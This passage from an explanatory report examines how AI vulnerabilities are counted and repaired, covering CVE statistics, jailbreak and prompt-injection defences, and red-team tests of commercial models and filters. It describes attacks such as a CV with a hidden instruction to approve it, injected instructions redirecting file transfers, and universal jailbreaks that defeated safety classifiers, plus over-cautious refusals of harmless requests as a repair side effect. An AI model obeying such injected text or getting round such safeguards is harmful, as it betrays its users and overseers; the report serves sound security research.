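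Removing the false alarms and every discussion about incompatibility leaves about 178,000 discussions. If only one in a hundred of those described a distinct vulnerability, there would be about 1,780 vulnerabilities, more than five times the number of discussions linked to a CVE number. The one in a hundred is a guess, and nobody has measured the real proportion.

Nguyen and colleagues also read 753 discussions and labelled each problem they found. Of the 1,525 labels, 84 per cent concerned software, infrastructure, dependencies or outside services, and 16 per cent concerned models or data. People who post on these sites don't have to meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, so that definition cannot be the only reason conventional flaws dominate the counts. But the sites attract programmers whose software has gone wrong, and an ordinary user who gets a harmful answer from a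 chatbot has little reason to post there.

Some flaws with CVE numbers are missing from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports from huntr, covering AI and other software, and found that 44.4 per cent of the CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws were not in the NVD. At that rate, a search of the NVD alone, such as Fluency's, would find only 100 of every 180 CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws. Ayala and Garcia blame part of the gap on NIST's processing problems in 2024. Their results are preliminary and include no equivalent figure for other software, so the gap may not be specific to AI.

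They also found that developers had fixed 50.5 per cent of the AI flaws, compared with 99.7 per cent of the others. But the AI reports came from September 2023 onwards and the other reports from before then, so developers had less time to fix the AI flaws.

Other flaws are never reported. More than a third of the vendors examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* had no public way to receive reports. Girnus and colleagues also suggest that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI platforms, because eight of the 35 AI flaws submitted to Trend Micro's bounty programme were in products of the Chinese company Tencent.

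Talos warns that CVE data does not capture jailbreaks, false statements by models or the extraction of training data. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts problems of this kind. Its categories cover security, ethics and performance, from adversarial examples to bias and toxic language. One entry concerns a model that classifies text as positive or negative, whose output for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country named.

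However, AVID is very small. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, along with 10 reports of concrete cases. The list of vulnerabilities stopped growing just as ordinary AI-related CVE records more than doubled. AVID depends on contributors to submit entries, so the pause does not show that models stopped failing. The country-name entry dates from 2025, although someone had described the problem publicly in March 2022.

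### Counts for 2026

The largest increase reported for 2026 comes from the security company Kaspersky, whose database combines CVE records with a Russian government list and GitHub's advisories. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services for the second quarter, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025. EngineerIT's article of the same title reports that 119 of them were critical, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. The critical share therefore fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth.

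Kaspersky's tenfold rise to 935 implies a count of about 94 in the last quarter of 2025. Trend Micro's count for that year averages more than 530 a quarter, so the two companies must define AI products very differently. Comparing Kaspersky's 935 with Trend Micro's average would give a rise of about 75 per cent instead of 900 per cent.

One program, OpenClaw, may account for much of the increase in Kaspersky's count. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that lets a language model run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Kaspersky reports more than 200 CVE records for it in the quarter. If the 935 includes all of these records, they make up more than a fifth of the total.

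Expel counts more than 1,250 records for products from 50 AI vendors. Among the tools it describes, the one with the most records is n8n, with 161. It automates tasks across hundreds of applications, and many of its functions involve no AI. Expel gives the number of records for OpenClaw as 102 in one place and 96 in another.

Expel also reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent of its AI-related records. This is three times the overall ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records in early 2026, but the two figures are not comparable because Expel's evidence includes published demonstrations and estimates of how likely an attack is, as well as observed attacks.

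Kaspersky's tenfold rise far exceeds the growth in the CVE list, which The Next Web puts at 45 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But AI's share of the list, which was 4.4 per cent in 2025, could still fall over 2026 as a whole. Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related records for 2026 and thought their share might exceed 5 per cent. Epoch AI had already counted 100,928 records in total by 21 November, so even 3,600 would be only 3.6 per cent, and a share above 5 per cent would require more than 5,000.

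### From a count to a rate

The comparison that Girnus and colleagues make for 2025 sets AI-related records against the whole list. AI-related records rose from 1,583 to 2,130, or by 34.6 per cent, while all records rose from 40,844 to 48,164, or by 17.9 per cent. Since the second total includes the first, it is cleaner to remove the AI-related records from it. The remainder rose from 39,261 to 46,034, or by 17.3 per cent. Relative to other records, then, the AI count grew by:

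1.346 / 1.173 − 1 ≈ 15 per cent.

Girnus and colleagues take the faster growth as a sign that AI systems attract more attention from attackers. The figures cannot establish that, because a CVE record shows only that someone reported a flaw. Nor do they show that AI software became less secure. For that, an analyst would have to divide the count by some measure of how much AI software there was, or how hard people searched it:

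change in rate = 1.346 / (growth of the denominator) − 1.

Girnus and colleagues give no such denominator. The growth figures in this table are invented, to show how much the choice matters.

| If, from 2024 to 2025, | then the rate changed by |
|---|---|
| lines of AI code grew by 20% | +12% per line |
| AI products grew by 50% | −10% per product |
| users of AI products grew by 60% | −16% per user |
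| hours of search doubled | −33% per hour |

The number of AI flaws rose, but the rate fell if its denominator, such as the number of AI products, grew by more than 34.6 per cent. With Talos's count the threshold would be 96 per cent, so the definition of an AI flaw affects the rate as well as the total. Flaws per product rose faster for AI than for conventional software only if the ratio of AI products to conventional ones grew by less than 15 per cent.

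The denominators also serve different purposes. Dividing flaws by lines of code helps show how carefully programmers worked, and dividing them by hours of search helps show how hard the remaining flaws are to find. The number of users affects how much harm a flaw could do.

Lai and colleagues published enough data to calculate vulnerability rates for the five frameworks they studied. The counts below cover vulnerabilities they identified themselves, most of which had no CVE number. A commit is one recorded change to a project's code.

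| Framework | Vulnerabilities | Per million lines of code | Per thousand commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 730 | 14.4 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 400 | 17.0 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 109 | 1.6 |
| Caffe | 70 | 1,050 | 5.5 |
| Keras | 45 | 232 | 5.7 |

TensorFlow has the most vulnerabilities, Caffe has the most per line of code and OpenCV has the most per commit. PyTorch has the lowest rate on both measures, although it has about five times as many vulnerabilities as Keras. Neither rate accounts for search effort, which was unequal. Google had audited TensorFlow systematically, and Lai and colleagues had used TensorFlow's advisories to test and improve their search terms, so their method was probably better at finding flaws in TensorFlow than in the other projects.

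## Experiments that repair a model and test it again

Most AI-related entries in vulnerability databases describe flaws in ordinary code, which an engineer can repair by changing identifiable lines. For example, after adding the missing permission check to Open WebUI, the engineer writes a regression test that runs whenever someone edits the program. The test logs in as a user with read-only access, tries to pin a message and confirms that the program refuses. A second test confirms that users with full access can still pin messages. Two accounts are enough because the program runs the same check for everyone.

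Code patches can also have drawbacks. CSET notes that the fixes for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown took a long time to arrive and made computers slower. Such problems are common in learned systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) warn that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, that this may worsen its performance on ordinary inputs, and that sometimes no fix is feasible.

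A developer who learns of a flaw in a model's behaviour can retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or limit what it can do. After any of these repairs, the developer has to test whether the repair also stops close variants of the failure and whether it damages behaviour that was fine before.

### Retraining against a known failure

*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) tested several ways of repairing small open models so that they resist jailbreaks. The tests used four kinds of jailbreak, on material that the repair had used ("seen") and on new material ("unseen"). They also included harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an over-cautious model refuses. The figures below are averages for Gemma 1.1, a Google model with seven billion parameters, before and after two of the repairs.

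| | Original model | Gradient ascent | SafePatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen jailbreaks that succeeded | 24.5% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Unseen jailbreaks that succeeded | 34.0% | 24.5% | 15.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 26.1% | 34.5% | 15.3% |
| Conversation score | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from examples of harmful answers, missed most of the unseen jailbreaks. It also made the model worse at conversation and more likely to refuse harmless requests. SafePatching, the paper's own method, avoided these side effects but still missed variants. For one kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate only from 46 to 40 per cent on unseen material but from 29 per cent to zero on seen material, so a developer who tested only the seen material would have declared that jailbreak fixed.

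Retraining can also fix one weakness but make another worse. CSET gives the example of a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank from an image classifier but makes it easier for them to make tanks appear where there are none.

Cost used to be a further obstacle. In 2022, CSET reported that OpenAI had left a bug in its GPT-3 model because retraining on corrected data would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Smaller repairs are now much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to retrain small open models, with about 30 minutes on one graphics processor for each attempt. The agents worked on ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Their score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement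 that they achieved:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one of them. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

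For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Retraining seems to help with unseen variants of a failure if developers train against varied versions of it rather than just one.

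The repairs made the failures less common but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Human experts also found the task hard. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed repairs for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it. For three of the seven failures, no proposal both passed the ability check and improved every benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks, whereas a code patch normally stays in place until someone edits the patched lines.

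Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that developers can nevertheless ship something close to a software patch. Their patch is a short block of learned numbers that goes in front of every prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It adds 0.003 per cent to the parameter count of a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained the patch to make the model imitate a safer one. It reduced toxic language and gender bias, and the text remained about as fluent as the safer model's.

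A vendor could distribute or withdraw such a patch as easily as a software update. But creating the patch requires a safer model to copy. The vendor also has to retest everything the model does because this block precedes every prompt, whereas a code patch matters only when the program reaches the changed lines.

Some repairs even improve a model's ordinary work. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes two ways of retraining a small Llama model to follow its instructions more reliably. The test was the easiest part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that contains prompt injections. Injections succeeded in 4.24 per cent of cases before the repair, 0.91 per cent after the first kind of training and none after both kinds. Under attack, the model completed 25 per cent of user tasks before the repair,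 32 per cent after the first kind of training and 28 per cent after both.

These percentages fit 14, 3 and 0 successful injections in 330 trials, so even the last result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.9 per cent. The starting rate may also have been low because a model that completes only a quarter of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too.

### A Go program that kept losing to the same idea

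The board game Go suits experiments in repairing learned systems, because its rules are fixed and nobody disputes what counts as a loss. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version of it in 97 per cent of games. That opponent, which amateurs can beat, exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

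KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the repaired program never lost to the original opponent. But a slight variant of the same strategy won 92 per cent of games against it, and training that variant took 8 per cent of the computation used to train the repaired program. Searching more deeply before each move helped KataGo, but another variant still won 56 per cent of games against a later version with very deep search.

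Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds, each time training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. With moderate search or more, the final version beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games even against very deep search. They also tried a different neural network design, which lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker adapted to it.

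The repairs did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at a moderate depth of search, but only 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

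A human player would say most of these attacks exploit one weakness, which is easy to explain to a novice. KataGo had to learn the variants separately, so its flaws are as hard to count as those behind the 200 lock-picking prompts.

### Larger models and more training

KataGo's failures raise the question of whether making models larger would solve the problem. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this on two families of language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to make simple decisions, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. They then added text to the inputs that was designed to turn correct answers into wrong ones.

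Size alone did not reliably make a model harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On junk mail, a model in the same family did worse than another with less than a fiftieth of its parameters. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data along with the right answers, was much more dependable. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds took it below 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so repair need not cause the kind of damage that gradient ascent did to Gemma.

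The repair again protected less well against variants of the attack. During training, the hostile text always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues moved it slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but no model reliably resisted it when it was placed at the beginning.

They also compared what the two sides spend. Let D be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time. The results roughly follow:

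A ∝ D^s,

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who did four times as much training would only double the attacker's costs. But larger models gave the defender a better starting point on this curve. Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if that trend continues, which their data cannot confirm.

Research on image classifiers has a longer record. CSET describes a contest to make them robust. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and subtle alterations still fooled it more than half the time. Howe and colleagues cite later work in which larger networks and more training data made classifiers more robust, though two studies of these trends concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. Published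 defences have repeatedly failed when determined attackers retested them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, cite the verdict that a decade of work and thousands of papers on images brought "limited progress". The guarantees that Cohen and colleagues proved are an exception, but they cover only small changes to an image.

### Filters that need continual repair

Peng and colleagues took these failures as a reason to stop looking for a perfect defence. They tested how well an operator can repair a filter after seeing one example of each of several jailbreak techniques. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations for each technique, then retrained the filter on these and harmless prompts.

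The success rate of new attacks that used the same techniques fell by 99.6 per cent, averaged over three models. The rate for unseen variants of those techniques fell by 93.6 per cent. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. A filter built from text patterns also did well against the techniques it had seen, but was much less effective against variants.

After a reduction of 93.6 per cent, about one in sixteen of the attacks that used to work still does. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about sixteen times as many to succeed, which may deter a casual user more than a determined one. The unseen attacks were variants of known techniques, so the experiment does not show how the filter would handle a new technique. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, since otherwise there would be no example to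 learn from.

A filter can also get worse without anyone changing it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a filter trained on one month of prompts eventually became ineffective as attackers changed their methods. Repairing a filter is therefore more like updating a list of known viruses than correcting a line of code.

For AI agents that browse the web, filters have produced some very low attack success rates. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested a separate model that checks for prompt injections. Without the guard, more than 84 per cent of attacks on one agent succeeded. With the largest version of the guard, the success rate was 0 per cent in most settings across the two agents tested. The agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the guard on. The loss was larger for shopping tasks, which have more steps that depend on each other, so one needless interruption can make the rest fail.

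### How many prompts a retest needs

A result of 0 per cent may also mean that the test was too small. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues gets more information from a small test, because it uses each prompt's probability of failure and not just one answer. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they found that it roughly follows:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k).

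They estimated the constants c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then used the formula to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

If Q is 0.1 per cent for n = 100 and 1 per cent for n = 1,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of prompts (n) | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
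|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

If a tester tries each of 1,000 prompts once, even the riskiest will probably get a harmless answer. Among 100,000 prompts, she should expect to find one that gets a harmful answer in about one of every eight tries.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 prompts, 72 per cent were that close. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

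Developers could use the same method on a repaired model. A test of a few hundred prompts may find no failures whether the repair made each failure ten times rarer or a thousand times rarer, but the probabilities measured with this method would differ. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, so a forecast based on last year's jailbreaks could miss variants like those that beat KataGo.

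### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection seems to be the AI flaw most similar to a conventional one. NVIDIA compared it to SQL injection, which can occur when a website inserts the text a visitor types in a search box into its own commands in SQL, the language most databases use. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as something to search for.

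David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that this remedy has no equivalent for language models. He imagines a recruiter asking a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as one text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's request, but he thinks these measures try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

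He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If those actions would be unacceptable, the job may not suit a language model.

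David C is right that the two systems handle text differently, but that difference does not establish how often injections succeed. Developers can make them much rarer, as the retrained Llama model and the web guard show. His argument is also about current models, and he claims only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. A future model that kept instructions and data separate internally would weaken his case.

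The history of SQL injection could be used to argue for or against drawing conclusions about AI from software. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that, after a decade of break-ins, better defaults made the flaw rare in websites. Like Android's memory errors, it declined because developers changed how they built software. If he is right about language models, their developers cannot yet make that kind of change, and a similar decline may not follow.

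### Limiting what the model may do

David C's main advice is to accept that the model can be fooled and to constrain it with rules in ordinary code. One such rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, should not be able to open the company's payroll.

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this approach in more detail. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot use any tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action. If a hidden instruction changes the address to which a file should go, the policy can block the transfer, even though the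 model that read the instruction returned the wrong address.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *CapLite* (2026) describes the full benchmark as having 97 user tasks and 949 combinations of a task with an attacker's goal. In 20 of those combinations, the attacker only wants a certain sentence to appear in the assistant's answer. Rules about tools cannot be expected to prevent this, because it requires no tool.

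Separating the plan from the data also has a practical drawback. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to groups of agents, reports that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. It describes this as a small job that developers do once for each set of tools.

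*LivePI* (2026) also reported good results with a two-layer defence for OpenClaw, the assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer. The defence added seven custom rules to the built-in ones. No attack in the tests succeeded, and the defence interfered little with a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. But the custom rules did not cover many of the tools those tasks needed, so the defence might interfere more in daily use.

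Other experiments were less encouraging. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared nine defences on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Limits on actions worked well against attacks that tried to cross a boundary the developers had defined, but failed against attacks that misled the agent's reasoning in ways that suited its context. The limits also took up to three times as much computation because they relied on additional models as supervisors.

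*INFUSE* (2026) tested two control systems, Progent and one that followed CaMeL's central principle, on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. On five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each arm of the test, neither system clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which this was measured. Both systems were adapted for this setting, and *INFUSE* does not claim that the result holds for every version of them.

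The kind of agent probably explains much of the disagreement. A banking assistant has a few well-defined tools, and a developer can say in advance which payments a task requires. An agent with a command line can do almost anything through one tool, so a rule that leaves it useful may also permit many attacks.

Where such limits work, they also change which flaws can be counted. If CaMeL's policy allowed a transfer it should have blocked, an engineer could find and correct the faulty rule and add a regression test, and the flaw could get a CVE number. No record would show that the model behind the policy was still as easy to fool as before.

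## Tests, bounties and incidents in deployed AI systems

A released AI product combines a model with filters, monitors and staff who respond to reports, and its developers repair it between rounds of testing. If those repairs leave fewer flaws to find, as they slowly seem to have done in OpenBSD's old code, returning testers should need longer each time to break the product. Several groups record the hours or money they spend, so this can be checked.

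### The same testers, successive models

The longest record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the testers found at least one in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

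UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, and found that the later one took more effort to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new one. UK AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to developers' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

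Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, because the time to a first success varies a lot by chance. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute, the second test would still have a 1 in 43 chance of taking at least 42 times as long as the first. So luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

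The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a presentation of UK AISI's work, reports that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For biological misuse, the time ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours across recent models from different companies. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can switch off an open-weight model's filters or train away its refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

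More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, and capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into defences. If so, the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the time needed to break a model is a result of that work, and it could reverse if a company did less of it for its next model.

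### The models of 2026

UK AISI's later tests concern cyberattacks, which developers seem to find harder to block than biological misuse. In the spring of 2026, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

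OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several further rounds of testing on the next model. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and UK AISI tested it again. In every round the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks it received, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

Unlike an outside attacker, these testers could read the conversation-monitoring model's reasoning, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. "Within hours" therefore probably underestimates the time an equally skilled outsider would need. The system card does not list the hours spent on each round, so readers cannot tell from it whether the second jailbreak took longer to find than the first. That comparison would be the closest equivalent to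 the studies of old code in OpenBSD.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the most effective jailbreak it found, the model completed 10 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite all the safeguards. After repairs, it completed none with the same attack. Four outside organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

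OpenAI accepts in the system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the risky biological material but only 80.6 per cent of the risky cyber material, which fits the difference in how quickly testers bypass the safeguards in the two areas.

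On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. These rates are for the models themselves, before any filter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, much as programmers run regression tests. A fixed set of attacks can show that old failures have become rarer, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one, and the overview doesn't report that time.

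### Paying strangers to break a filter

Anthropic has published more about testing effort than most developers. Its constitutional classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme to test them, in which participants had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

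The headline figure of thousands of hours is an estimate based on a survey of participants about their time. Anthropic paid $50 per response and almost $3,000 in total, which implies about 60 responses. It estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours overall (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The tested version also refused many harmless requests, which weakens the result because a filter that blocked every request would pass the test however long it lasted.

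In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less restrictive version of its classifiers to the public. UK AISI reports that people found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of testing. A year later UK AISI announced an automated method that also defeated the classifiers, and believed it was the first automated attack to do so. The method needed to know only whether the classifiers had blocked each input. The human testing had therefore not shown how much protection the classifiers offered against an automated attack that could try many variations.

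The 3,700 hours can't be compared with the 7 hours in UK AISI's report either, because Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including people who failed, while UK AISI reported the time of an expert who succeeded. If 100 amateurs each spend 30 hours without success and one expert succeeds in 10, Anthropic's method gives 3,010 hours and UK AISI's gives 10.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a successor that needs less compute. Testers again had to find one jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, now eight, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

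This rate divides flaws found by search effort, which the CVE list never provides, but it depends on which queries Anthropic counted as attempts at an attack. Some people seemed to be using their free access for other things, so Anthropic counted only the queries of users who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused. If half of those queries were still ordinary work, the true rate per attempt would be twice as high. Participants also reported their own development times.

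### Hundreds of jailbreaks, or a price

The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI published a count and a cost for the same four models in July 2026. Its post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the aim as finding what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each model reliably. The testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them all on every model. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks. The results below come from the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

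| Model | Jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The counts depend on the design of the search. Grok had 3.5 times as many jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert-guided search. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks of each kind, it would have found roughly twice as many jailbreaks in both models. The effort needed for the first success would hardly have changed, which is an advantage of measuring effort. The 448 jailbreaks in Grok are also combinations of the same 60 or so techniques, so counting them raises the same problem as counting the 200 lock-picking prompts.

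If 1,500 attacks all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 500 attacks of the same kind would succeed, but they learn very little about other kinds. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its launch. FAR.AI, using public techniques a few weeks later, found none. By then, OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks it knew about. UK AISI's testers also had privileged access and invented their own attacks. Whether a model looks unbreakable or breakable within hours can therefore depend on who tests it.

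FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning that a model that fails is easy to break but a model that passes may still not be secure. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results don't fully assess Gemini's safety. Neither the count nor the cost measures how much harm a jailbreak could do.

The number of jailbreaks found in a model may have little to do with their consequences. The 448 jailbreaks in Grok had no effect comparable to that of a single one reported in Claude Fable 5. Soon after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. CybersecAsia reports that the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic restored it with an updated filter that it said blocked the exploit in more than 99 per cent of cases. AI Frontiers'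 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the flaw as an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak, and a jailbreak that narrow might not have met FAR.AI's threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released a first framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the framework concerns cybersecurity safeguards and should help developers decide which weaknesses to deal with first. The rating would serve a similar purpose to the CVSS score in a CVE record, though for different harms.

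### Open competitions and reports that need a pattern

Competitions involve far more people than private tests. UK AISI held one with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which members of the public tried to make AI agents break their rules. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models, elicited more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and broke every model.

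About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, the first success would take about 29 tries on average, but the chance must have varied greatly between models, tasks and entrants. The total of 62,000 is a count of successes, not flaws, because entrants could use one idea many times and on several models.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, in which participants had to submit something closer to a flaw report. In August 2024, 495 people examined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to demonstrate a pattern of failure rather than a single bad answer, and the pattern had to be one that the model's documentation did not adequately disclose. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether each report justified a change, and participants won cash for successful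 reports. The exercise was in effect a trial of a separate reporting system for model flaws, which two of the paper's co-authors, Cattell and Ghosh, had helped propose.

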